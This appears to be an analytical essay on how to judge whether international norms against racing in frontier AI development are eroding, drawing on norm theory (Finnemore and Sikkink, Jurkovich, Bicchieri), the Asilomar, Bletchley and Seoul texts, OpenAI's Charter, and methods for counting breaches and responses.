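# Are international norms against racing in AI development eroding? How to judge

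## What a norm against racing in AI would forbid, and what erosion means

Many governments, companies and researchers have said that developers of the most capable AI systems should not sacrifice safety to get ahead of their rivals. Political scientists would call this expectation a norm if enough of those concerned actually share it. But the expectation is new and developers are still competing, so it is not obvious that a working norm exists, let alone that it is eroding.

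The evidence from November 2026 was mixed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed the initial stage of training its next model until at least January. The day it announced this, the two top executives of OpenAI, a competitor, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Google meanwhile introduced three new models, described in its *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026), and President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that his government would not let anyone "stifle" the technology, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. Although Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from both companies that month.

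One observer might see a norm failing, because a major developer and a head of state acted as if it did not bind them. Another might see a norm forming, because two leading companies now publicly accept a disadvantage and give reasons that would also apply to their rivals. A third might say that there was no norm to break and everyone did what suited them. All three can agree on every fact in the previous paragraph and still differ over what the words mean and what counts as evidence.

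### The basic terms

A **norm** is a shared expectation about what actors of a certain kind ought to do, as distinct from what they usually do. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) defines it as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", a definition most scholars of international politics accept, and singles out "oughtness" as the quality that sets norms apart from other rules. In a cinema, keeping quiet during the film is a norm, but eating popcorn is not, however common it is, because nobody thinks less of a person who goes without.

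**Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the companies covered by a norm for frontier developers change over time. Meta, for example, launched models on 12 October 2026 that it says can compete at the frontier (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). If Meta is right, it is one of the companies whose conduct matters most.

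**Racing** means developing frontier AI faster, or with less safety work, than the developer would think acceptable if no rival were close. A delivery driver is racing in this sense if she normally drives down a village street at 50 kilometres an hour but goes 70 because a competitor's van is behind her.

A **breach** is an act that the norm forbids, such as talking on the phone in a cinema. The **response** is what others say and do afterwards. People nearby may hush the caller, fetch an usher, say nothing, or take out their own phones. Silence and imitation count as responses along with criticism and penalties, because the next person tempted to make a call learns from all of them.

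**Norm strength** is how firmly people accept a norm and how much it shapes what they do, how they justify it and how others respond. If someone takes a phone call in a theatre where the norm against doing so is strong, he apologizes and leaves. If the norm is weak, he asks what the problem is, and half the row seems to agree with him. Finnemore and Sikkink treat strength as a matter of degree, so the question of whether a norm exists will often have no clear yes-or-no answer.

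**Erosion** is a lasting fall in a norm's strength from an earlier, demonstrated level. If cinema audiences gradually stop hushing people who talk on the phone, and those people stop lowering their voices, the norm has eroded after several years of this. One noisy Saturday doesn't count as erosion because the change has to last. The norm also can't erode in a town where audiences have always talked through films. Showing that a norm against racing in AI is eroding therefore requires identifying a time when it was stronger and giving evidence that it was.

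### Habits, laws, promises and shared interests

Several other things produce orderly behaviour, and from a distance they look much like norms.

A habit is regular behaviour that no one considers obligatory. If a company that has always launched its models in spring launches one in autumn, people may be surprised, but they will not disapprove. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that observers recognise norm-breaking by the disapproval it provokes, but that when actors have fully absorbed a norm, conforming to it provokes no reaction. Compliance with a strong norm is therefore hard to tell from habit. The difference tends to show only when someone deviates, or feels obliged to explain why they might.

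Laws come from legislatures and treaties, and officials apply them. A law can support a norm, but either can exist without the other. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, pointed out in August 2026 that AI developers had no formal agreement to pause or slow down. This is evidence against a treaty or contract, but a norm could still exist, since most of what people expect of one another has never been in a formal agreement.

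A promise binds only the developer that makes it. Anthropic said in November that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. The wait is meant to slightly slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems in a repeating loop. Anthropic would break its promise if it skipped the wait, but Google would violate a norm by not waiting only if a wider community had come to think that every frontier developer ought to wait. Promises can help a norm form, but several separate promises do not by themselves create a shared expectation about what any developer in that position should do.

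Shared interests are the hardest of the four to separate from norms. Drivers keep to the same side of the road largely to avoid crashing, and would do so even if nobody considered it a duty. A developer might likewise delay a model because an accident would ruin the company. Checking whether restraint hurts the actor helps somewhat, because restraint that does needs an explanation beyond shared interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of his announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Share prices move for many reasons, and one day's trading does not prove that the delay paid for itself, but the rise is a reason not to assume that restraint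 is always a sacrifice. Interests and norms can also work together. Finnemore and Sikkink reject the habit of treating norms and rational choice as opposites, because people often pursue their interests by trying to change what others regard as proper.

### Why ordinary competition is not racing

A norm against racing would still let companies develop AI and compete by cutting prices, hiring one another's researchers, spending heavily on chips and trying to build the better product. In the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he still argued for slowing down. This is usually called **pacing**, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

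Arbel and Tokson (2026) draw a similar distinction in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that if policymakers dropped the idea of a race that must be won, normal competitive pressure would continue and development would not stall, but developers would have more room to test their systems, if only to avoid liability. Siegler compares competition under such a rule to Formula One under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. They still want to win, and the contest resumes when the track is clear.

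In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as reported in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). If OpenAI had released the model despite these doubts because a competitor was about to launch, that would have been racing. Hurrying to release a model that did meet the bar before the competitor launched would have been ordinary competition.

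Under this definition, neither speed nor low standards are enough on their own to show racing. A developer with better tools may go faster without lowering any standard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. A company that would cut the same corners without competitors is careless, and people may rightly condemn it, but it has not broken a norm against racing.

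This precision makes violations harder to identify, because nobody outside a company can directly see what it would have done without a rival. Observers have to rely on indirect signs, such as a testing period that shrinks just after a competitor's launch. The company's own account is weak evidence, since a manager could say "our rivals left us no choice" whether or not it was true. Arbel and Tokson suggest that the race may put real pressure on developers or may merely give a "convenient alibi" to those that already neglect safety.

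### Two kinds of race

Writers use "the AI race" for a contest between states and for a contest between companies, often in the same paragraph. Specialists have not settled on one meaning either. The collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) has no single definition of a race, and one of its footnotes cites an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that distinguishes five races between the United States and China alone.

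In an arms race, governments compete. Each watches what the other might do with a military advantage, and its leaders answer to allies, armed forces and the public at home. A commercial race is between companies, which explain themselves to customers, investors, employees and regulators. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting military "win" would require permanently disabling the other side, whereas AI products show few of the network effects that would let an early leader keep its market. Brundage, a contributor to the 2025 collection, thinks fierce rivalry tempts both companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, but he sees this already happening in the commercial sector.

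Confusing a norm among governments with a norm among companies makes evidence look more decisive than it is. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, wrote that Trump treated AI leadership as a contest with China while leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown. Trump's refusal is good evidence about whether the US government accepts a norm of restraint, but much weaker evidence about whether AI companies accept one among themselves. A government that praises speed can still make restraint harder for companies to keep up. Agreement among a few American companies would also be only a norm within one industry in one country. It would count as international only if there were some sign that governments, or developers in China and elsewhere, held the same expectation.

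### Two measures, and how they can disagree

One way to judge whether a norm is weakening is to count breaches. By this test, the norm is weaker if more actors do the forbidden thing or do it more often. The test is appealing because a norm is supposed to affect conduct, and conduct is what hurts people. Press coverage often reasons this way from a single case. The day after Meta's October launch, the headline over Forlini (2026), *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, said that the new models "kill any hopes" of pacing the frontier, and the line beneath it said that coordinated efforts are doomed if one party does not comply. But a launch does not by itself show that Meta did less safety work than it would have done without rivals, so it is not clear that there was a breach.

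The other measure is how people respond to a breach. Others may object, demand an explanation or withdraw cooperation, or they may accept it and do the same, and the actor may or may not make excuses. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of American land mines in South Korea. The United States kept using them, which would count as a breach, but American officials felt compelled to explain why. Without a norm against mines, they would have had nothing to explain. Finnemore and Sikkink also have a methodological reason for separating a norm's strength from behaviour. If "strong norm" simply means "few breaches", the norm's strength can't explain why breaches are few.

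The frequency of breaches and the response to them can lead to different conclusions about whether a norm is eroding. In a bakery, for example, 2 in every 100 customers jump the queue one year and 10 in every 100 the next. In both years the other customers protest every time, and the baker sends the offender to the back. The norm is five times weaker if judged by the frequency of breaches, but as strong as ever if judged by the response. The likelier explanation for the increase is that the shop has become busier, which makes jumping the queue more tempting.

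In a second bakery, the rate of queue-jumping falls instead, from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100. In the first year, people object when someone pushes in. By the second year, they say nothing, and the baker serves whoever is in front of him. Their responses show that the norm has decayed, even though violations are rarer. Perhaps the shop has lost customers and seldom has a queue. If the crowds return, the low rate is unlikely to last.

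These examples make the second measure look more reliable than it is, because protest in a bakery is easy to observe and usually sincere. Companies and governments have more reason to pretend. A developer may denounce a rival's launch because it fears for its own sales, or condemn haste in public and copy it a month later. Silence is ambiguous too, since people may no longer care about a breach or may never have found out about it. Counting breaches relies on acts rather than words, but it treats every breach as weakening the norm. It therefore leaves out counterfactual validity, a norm's ability to remain binding even though someone has broken it. Neither measure is obviously the right one before anyone has tested it on cases where the outcome is known.

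### The order of the work

The order in which we assess the evidence matters because an early mistake undermines the later steps. The first step is to state the norm precisely enough to show whom it binds and what it forbids. Otherwise, one person will count every new model as a breach and another will count none. The next step is to check whether the norm ever took hold, because it can't erode if it didn't.

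Only then is it worth counting breaches and then recording the response to each, including cases where nobody responded. The two records should stay separate so that a rise in one cannot hide a fall in the other. Both measures can then be calibrated against past arms races and contests over other technologies, where the fate of the norms is known, by asking which measure would have given the better warning at the time.

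With that experience, one can apply both measures to what governments and AI companies have said and done, and finally compare the rival explanations that opened the puzzle of November 2026. If a norm is failing, there should be evidence that it was once stronger, such as objections that people used to make and no longer do. If a norm is forming, demands for justification should be spreading to actors who previously ignored them. If there was never a norm, self-interest alone should explain both the restraint and the haste, and few people should have thought that a developer who hurried owed anyone an explanation.

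## Stating the norm and checking that it ever took hold

Judging whether a norm has eroded requires a baseline: a rule specific enough to break, and a date by which the people concerned shared it. The phrase "norms against racing" is too loose for this because it covers several rules. People may have accepted some of them years before others, and may never have accepted the rest.

### Four candidate norms

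Someone who objects to racing in AI could be relying on any of at least four rules. These are only candidate norms so far, because stating a rule does not show that anyone accepts it.

| Candidate | The rule | Who is bound | A clear breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-cutting norm | Do not cut safety work to get ahead of a rival. | Developers of frontier AI | A company cuts a planned ten-week safety test to four weeks so that it can launch first. |
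| Acceleration norm | Do not go faster than you think acceptable because a rival might. | Developers of frontier AI | A company builds a much larger model than its own managers think wise, on a rumour that a rival is about to. |
| Assistance norm | Stop competing with a careful developer that is close to success, and help it. | Frontier developers other than the leader | A company that is clearly behind a careful leader carries on with its own project. |
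| Military norm | Do not seek decisive military advantage through AI. | Governments | A government starts a crash programme meant to leave its rivals defenceless. |

The corner-cutting and acceleration norms together cover racing, but a developer can obey one while breaking the other. The company that built too large a model because of a rumour might still have tested it for the full ten weeks. The assistance norm is more demanding than either, because a company could compete at a careful pace for years and still break it. OpenAI made a similar distinction in a post on safety, saying that developers cooperate "not by ceasing to compete". The military norm concerns a government's purpose, so a government could break it even if it developed AI slowly and tested it very well.

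### Jurkovich's test

In *What Isn't a Norm?* (2019), the political scientist Michelle Jurkovich sets out a test for telling norms from the things people mistake for them. In her account, a norm has a sense of ought, a defined actor and a specific action expected of that actor. A community must share all three, and they must be specific enough that people could identify a violator. Jurkovich was writing about human rights, where she thought scholars had used the word "norm" too broadly, but her test works for other subjects.

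If any one part is missing, the result is not a norm. Without the ought, it is only a habit. "Nobody should have to live on the streets" has an ought but no actor. Jurkovich classes it as a moral principle and points out that people who share it may feel only sadness about homelessness, because there is no one in particular to blame. "The world should avoid an AI race" also lacks a specific actor.

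The "ought" in a norm also has to be an obligation. Jurkovich borrows an example from the philosopher J. O. Urmson, in which a soldier throws himself on a live grenade to save his squad. Everyone admires him, but no one could have told him beforehand that he ought to do it. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Giving to charity is a more ordinary example, since someone might praise a friend for sponsoring a child abroad but would not scold a friend who sponsored nobody.

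Praise is poor evidence of a norm, because people praise both acts that duty requires and acts that go beyond it. If commentators applaud Anthropic for delaying its next model, they may think that every developer must do the same, or they may think that Anthropic was unusually generous. Their reaction when another company doesn't delay helps show which they believe, because they would condemn that company for breaking a norm only if they thought delay was required. Jurkovich concludes that the response to a violation is both necessary and sufficient evidence of a norm.

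Taken literally, "necessary" is too strong, since there are no responses to observe if nobody has yet broken the norm. Jurkovich also writes of the reaction we should *expect* if someone broke the rule, and that version is easier to defend. She gives less weight than Finnemore and Sikkink do to the reasons people offer for their conduct, but the two views are closer than they look. A donor may say she gave because it seemed right, whether or not she had a duty to give. But the American officials who explained why they still needed land mines in Korea were answering an accusation, or expecting one. So a company's excuses for not being careful are better evidence of a norm than its account of why it was careful, which is weak evidence.

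The corner-cutting norm does best of the four candidates on this test. Its actors are the frontier developers of the day. The obligation is familiar, because people in most industries already blame companies that skimp on safety to beat a competitor. The action is specific as long as the developer has said in advance what safety work it will do, because outsiders can then compare the plan with what happened. Without a plan, it is hard to say what the developer cut, and the rule becomes no more specific than the moral principle that AI should be safe.

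The acceleration norm applies to the same actors, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a company sped up because of a rival. So people could share this norm for years and hardly ever be able to enforce it.

The assistance norm specifies a clear action but probably doesn't carry an obligation to take it. Giving up one's own project to help a competitor looks more like heroic self-sacrifice than an ordinary duty.

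The military norm is clear about whom it applies to, but not about what "decisive" means. Armed forces always seek some advantage, much of their work is secret, and no one has defined when an advantage becomes decisive. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that a new norm always has to compete with older ones. Here it would compete with a strong one, governments' belief that they have a duty to protect their citizens. A defence minister who passed up a decisive advantage might be blamed at home for the restraint that the candidate norm requires.

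A last requirement is to say who is supposed to share the norm. Jurkovich complains that scholars often don't specify this, so readers can't tell whether the norm is meant to be held by states, activists or the public. For example, AI researchers might share the norm against cutting corners while the executives who set launch dates do not.

### How a norm spreads

A norm can partly pass the test, because communities come to share a rule gradually. Finnemore and Sikkink describe this process as a life cycle with three stages.

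In the first stage, emergence, a few committed people, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker. His experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the Red Cross and to campaign for armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutral. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from and, at the international level, they usually need the support of some governments.

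The second stage is a cascade. Once a critical mass of states has adopted the norm, others follow quickly, often without pressure from their own citizens. The early adopters praise states that conform and criticise those that don't. Governments adopt the norm because they want to seem legitimate, to belong, or to think well of themselves.

In the third stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted. Few people now discuss whether women should be allowed to vote, for example. Repetition and professional training help bring this about, as when medical schools teach doctors to value life above all else.

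Many norms never take hold. The campaign against alcohol was powerful and had many of the same organisers as the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, but it never reached a critical mass internationally.

Whether evidence points to erosion depends on the norm's stage. Open argument about whether developers may race is expected while a norm is emerging. If the norm had been internalised, the same argument would be alarming, because people would be reopening a question they had treated as closed. Jurkovich would object to the phrase "emerging norm", because she thinks no norm exists until a community shares the expectation. Calling the four rules candidates avoids this dispute.

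#### The tipping point

A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that it rarely comes before one-third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 until 1930 to reach twenty states, about a third of those then in existence. About 48 more gave women the vote in the next twenty years. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster. By May 1997, 60 states supported it, again about a third, and by that December 124 had joined the treaty.

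These figures come from norms that succeeded, so they don't show how often a norm reached a third of states and then stalled. Finnemore and Sikkink also concede that no one has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. One-third is better treated as a rough minimum than as a threshold that guarantees success.

Which states adopt the norm matters as well as how many. "International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" calls a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to banning them, but France and Britain made them, and their decision to back the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped set off the cascade of support for the ban. States can also be critical because of their moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela.

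The United States and China are critical by the first criterion, since a rule against racing would achieve little if the leading developers' home governments rejected it, even if sixty governments with no frontier developers signed. Finnemore and Sikkink do not think that every critical state has to agree, and the land mine norm spread although the United States stayed out. But a holdout would do more damage to a rule against racing, because a mine ban still protects people wherever states observe it, while a leading country that races gives the others a new reason to race too.

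It is even less clear how to apply the one-third rule to companies, because scholars derived it from the behaviour of states. With nine frontier developers, three would be enough to meet the threshold, and the other six could carry on racing. It seems more sensible to ask which companies are critical, meaning those that could defeat the norm's purpose by not adopting it.

Finnemore and Sikkink also review research on which norms succeed. Norms are more likely to succeed if they are clear and specific, or if they protect innocent people from bodily harm, especially when a short chain of events connects the act to the injury. A land mine injures its victim directly, whereas a shortened safety test may lead to nothing, or to an accident two years later in another company's product. This is a reason to expect any norm against racing to spread slowly, and to doubt claims that one was firmly in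 place within a few years.

### What the founding texts commit people to

Five documents published between 2017 and 2024 are the natural places to look for the norm's baseline. They are often and fairly described as commitments to AI safety, but committing to reduce risk is different from committing not to race.

#### Asilomar, 2017

The earliest statement is the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that came out of a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The fifth, headed "Race Avoidance", is that "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, explained the institute's worry that developers have a strong incentive to hurry, because whoever makes a breakthrough first gets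 the money, prestige and market power.

The principle includes an obligation, an actor and an action, but the action is cooperation between teams, which is an awkward fit for its clear purpose of preventing corner-cutting. A team could breach the wording by never speaking to its rivals, even if it kept its own standards high, and a team that cut its tests after attending every joint meeting would have some defence. The principle is still the best early statement of the norm against corner-cutting.

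Another Asilomar principle, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided," resembles the military norm but differs in two ways. It doesn't specify an actor, which makes it a moral principle in Jurkovich's sense, and it covers only weapons that can kill without human control, a narrow reading that the Future of Life Institute (2017) itself confirmed. A government could renounce all such weapons and still seek decisive advantage through AI that plans campaigns or breaks into enemy networks. The final principle, that superintelligence should serve all humanity and not one state or organisation, comes closer to the military norm but doesn't specify an actor either.

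The institute counts 5,720 signatures, all from individuals, so they are some evidence of what AI researchers and interested members of the public thought in the years after 2017. They did not bind any company or government.

#### OpenAI's Charter, 2018

The assistance norm comes from OpenAI's Charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a competitive race with too little time for precautions. It wrote that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

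Few commitments in this field address racing so directly. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* restated the clause as helping other organisations "instead of racing with them". But the clause has many conditions, and OpenAI itself would have to judge whether they were met. If a rival put its own chances at 60 per cent and OpenAI put them at 40, or if both agreed on 60 but OpenAI's managers thought the rival a little careless, OpenAI could keep competing and outsiders could not easily show that it had broken its word. The company also left the details to case-by-case agreements, and the same Charter committed it to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities.

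More importantly, this clause was one company's promise, and nothing in the Charter shows that anyone thought other developers had the same duty. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a later statement by OpenAI's chief executive, doesn't include the clause, but the omission of one company's promise can't by itself show that an industry norm has eroded.

#### Bletchley, 2023

At the AI Safety Summit in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They agreed that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and affirmed that its developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making their systems safe, through testing, evaluation and other suitable measures.

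So there is an actor, an obligation and some actions, but nothing about racing. The governments did not mention rivalry between developers or between states, and they did not ask anyone to slow down. They came closest when they cited the acceleration of investment as a reason to study the risks urgently. They also agreed to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. A minister could sign all this and then tell his country's companies to beat the Chinese without contradicting it.

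The signatories include the critical states, among them the United States and China. With New Zealand, which joined in October 2024, there are 29 countries, about 15 per cent of the 193 members of the United Nations and well short of a third. If these governments had agreed not to race, that would have been a strong sign of an emerging norm and could have served as an international baseline.

#### Seoul, 2024

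Leaders met again the following May, this time in Seoul. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the main texts. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer ministerial statement the next day. China signed neither. The ministers went one step further than at Bletchley by planning to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. Both groups treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals but did not address racing.

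Sixteen companies made a stricter pledge at the same summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces it in full. Each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them, and assess whether its models were close to reaching them. If it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu. The UK government announced the agreement as a world first.

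The pledge meets Jurkovich's requirements better than any of the other texts. It names the companies and specifies the action, and the companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the pledge is about risk and does not mention rivals, so it rules out only some racing. A company that crossed its own threshold because a competitor was about to launch would be in breach, since the pledge has no exception for competitive pressure. A company that cut testing from ten weeks to four might well not be in breach if its model stayed below the threshold. A company that doubled its pace out of fear would not be in breach either, provided that the risks remained tolerable by its own measure. And a company with no rivals could break the pledge through carelessness.

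The pledge also let companies change their approach over time, as long as they explained the change publicly. This weakens the commitment, but when a company revises a threshold, observers can use its explanation to judge whether it still regards the duty as binding.

#### Signing and sharing

Important signatories alone do not make any of these texts a norm. Jurkovich's example is the right to food. By January 2017, 165 states had ratified the main covenant that contains it. Yet in 2012, when at least four million people in Britain had trouble getting enough to eat, other governments did not shame Britain at the United Nations for it. In her view, this legal right was not a norm. The AI texts are weaker than the covenant because no state ratified them and none is legally binding.

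The Seoul pledge had some effect on what companies published. It called for a safety policy from every signatory by the next summit, in France. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such policies in December 2025, and ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories. Most of the signatories therefore took the first step, but the list doesn't show what people thought of the six missing from it, which is what Jurkovich would want to know.

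These five texts provide a starting point for some claims about erosion but not others. Someone who thinks that companies have abandoned a duty to stay below their own risk thresholds can point to May 2024, when they accepted it. Someone who thinks that AI researchers have lost interest in avoiding corner-cutting can start from 2017. But none of the texts shows that governments ever accepted a norm against racing, or against seeking decisive military advantage through AI. Anyone who claims that they did needs other evidence, such as governments criticising one another before 2025 for racing.

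### What people do and what they think others expect

A norm depends partly on beliefs that a public signature may not reveal. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguished an **empirical expectation**, a belief about what others do, from a **normative expectation**, a belief about what others think one should do. In her account, a social norm exists when enough people know a rule and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think one should.

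Both beliefs differ from a person's own opinion of the rule. If the chief executives of five frontier developers all privately thought that everyone should slow down, but each believed the other four would see slowing down as weakness and take advantage of it, all five would race and none would expect to be blamed. Their industry would have no norm against racing, even though a confidential poll would find 100 per cent support for a slower pace. If all five instead privately thought caution was a waste of time, but each believed the others would condemn a company that cut corners, they would probably all be careful. Their industry would then have a norm that none of them supported.

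The second norm is fragile, of course. It might collapse as soon as one executive said aloud what all five were thinking.

Bicchieri's distinction also helps explain why the frequency of breaches and the response to them can suggest different conclusions about a norm. News of a breach lowers people's empirical expectations, because they see that fewer others follow the rule than they had thought. Criticism of the breach supports their normative expectations. A developer that sees a rival cut corners and then hears everybody denounce it learns that others may not comply but still think one should. Whether it keeps complying depends on which lesson influences it more, and the first may matter a good deal in a race, where being the only careful company is a disadvantage.

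### Why support for slower AI is not yet a norm

Many people want AI development to slow down. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It has 31,810 signatures. The institute's statement of September 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It has 106,385 signatures.

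The larger number of signatures on the 2025 statement doesn't show that a norm was growing stronger, because the two campaigns asked for different things. The 2023 letter asked developers to take a specific action. The 2025 statement called for a ban, which governments would presumably have to impose, so a person could sign it and still think that companies may go as fast as they like until a ban exists. People who sign petitions also choose themselves, and the totals don't include those who saw the text and disagreed.

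Opinion polls with random samples solve the problem of self-selection but not the others. If 70 of every 100 adults tell a pollster that they would like AI companies to slow down, the poll has measured their preferences. They might hold a moral principle that applies to no particular actor, or they might consider slowing down admirable but not required, in which case they would applaud a company that slowed down and think no worse of one that didn't. They might also want legislation. Most respondents do not run AI companies. Their opinion can still matter, because they are customers and voters, but only if developers know and care about it.

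Jurkovich herself uses a poll to argue that a norm is absent. The United States has ratified the United Nations convention against torture, but in a 2016 Reuters poll, 63 per cent of Americans said that torture was "often" or "sometimes" justified and only 15 per cent said that it never was. This is good evidence that a treaty does not settle what the public believes, but weaker evidence about the norm, because the pollsters asked people whether they thought torture was justified, not what they believed other Americans would think of an official who ordered it. The same problem would weaken an inference from public support for slower AI to a norm against racing.

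To establish how strong the norm was at the start, researchers would have to survey people about a specific actor and act. They could describe a company that halved its safety testing to launch before a competitor, then ask respondents whether they would think worse of it, how many frontier developers they believe would do the same, and whether they think most people in the industry would disapprove. The first question would help show whether respondents see full testing as an obligation or as admirable but optional. The second would measure their empirical expectations, and the third their normative expectations.

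Survey answers from researchers and managers at the leading companies would be more useful than answers from the public, though such people are harder to reach and have reasons to sound responsible. For an international norm, the sample would need to include people in China as well as in the West, and each group would need to answer questions about the other. If American and Chinese engineers all said that developers should not cut corners, but each group believed that the other felt no such obligation, they would agree on the principle without having a shared norm. The same questions would also need to be repeated a few years later to show whether the expectation was eroding.

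## Counting breaches, and why a breach does not by itself refute a norm

Surveys can show what people in an industry expect of one another, but not whether anyone acts on those expectations. The most direct way to find out is to count how often people break the rule.

### The case for judging by conduct

A speech condemning corner-cutting is weak evidence that a chief executive accepts the norm, because it can be written in an afternoon. Finishing a ten-week safety test while a rival launches is much better evidence, because she may lose customers by waiting. If she skips the test and regrets it, even sincerely, the untested model is no safer.

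According to Romaniuk and Grice's *Norms, Norm Violations, and IR Theory* (2018), realists, who explain international politics mainly by states' power and their need to survive, tend to dismiss norms as rationalisations of self-interest. This view has force even for non-realists, because a rule that nobody follows doesn't constrain anyone. If every developer cut its tests whenever a rival came close, it would matter little that they all thought it wrong.

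Lawyers look at conduct too. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the two governments largely agreed about the rules on the use of force. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held that this was not enough to establish a rule of customary law. It also had to check that the practice of states confirmed the rule.

Compliance is only one possible measure of a norm's strength. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a review chapter, lists it alongside others, such as a norm's legal character, and notes that scholars assessing how robust norms are have often reached competing conclusions.

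### What to count

The number of breaches means little without the number of opportunities to commit one. If developers cut corners on 5 of 20 launches one year and on 10 of 100 a few years later, the number of breaches has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 25 to 10 per cent.

An **opportunity to breach** is an occasion on which someone bound by the norm could break it and has some reason to. For the norm against corner-cutting, a researcher could count each time a developer that had published a testing plan launched a frontier model within 60 days of a rival's launch. The 60-day limit is somewhat arbitrary, but the choice of definition can change the breach rate a great deal. The rate of drunk driving, for example, is tiny as a share of all car journeys but much higher as a share of midnight journeys home from pubs. Either measure is defensible if the researcher uses the same one throughout.

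This definition leaves out developers that publish no plan, so a company could escape the count by never promising anything. Listing such companies separately would be more sensible than treating them as compliant.

Researchers should also choose the periods they will compare before they look at the data. Otherwise it is easy to start from an unusually quiet year, which makes later years look like erosion. Each period should be long enough to include a fair number of opportunities to breach the norm. If the chance of a breach is 20 per cent on each of 40 independent occasions, the average is 8 breaches, but anything from about 3 to 13 would be unsurprising. A rise from 8 to 11 is therefore weak evidence of any change.

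A change in the list of actors can also distort the breach rate. Suppose that five developers have ten opportunities each to breach the norm and each does so once, which makes 5 breaches in 50, or 10 per cent. Five new companies then reach the frontier, and each breaches the norm four times in ten opportunities. The overall rate rises to 25 per cent, although none of the original five has changed its behaviour. The norm has failed to spread to the newcomers, which is a problem, but it hasn't weakened among the developers who had already accepted it. Reporting the two groups separately avoids the confusion.

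Finally, counting breaches requires a standard of evidence. A published plan can help outsiders show that a developer cut its safety work, but to show that it did so because of a rival, they need evidence such as internal messages or staff testimony. It seems best to tally breaches that meet this standard separately from suspected ones, and to apply the same standard in every period. The size of each breach is also worth recording, because a count alone gives a test that ended a day early the same weight as one that never happened.

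### Breaches that nobody sees

Even a careful count covers only the breaches that come to light. The relation is simple:

observed breaches = opportunities × breach rate × detection rate

The breach rate is the share of opportunities on which someone broke the norm, and the detection rate is the share of those breaches that outsiders discover.

Suppose developers have 40 opportunities to breach a norm in each of two periods. In the first period, they breach it 30 per cent of the time, and outsiders discover a quarter of the breaches. Then a new law protects whistleblowers and companies admit outside auditors, so in the second period outsiders discover three-quarters of the breaches, while the breach rate falls to 20 per cent.

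| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 40 | 40 |
| Breach rate | 30% | 20% |
| True breaches | 12 | 8 |
| Detection rate | 25% | 75% |
| Observed breaches | 3 | 6 |

If the number of breaches fell by a third as developers became more careful, but the number reported in newspapers doubled, anyone who relied on the headlines would wrongly think that the norm was collapsing.

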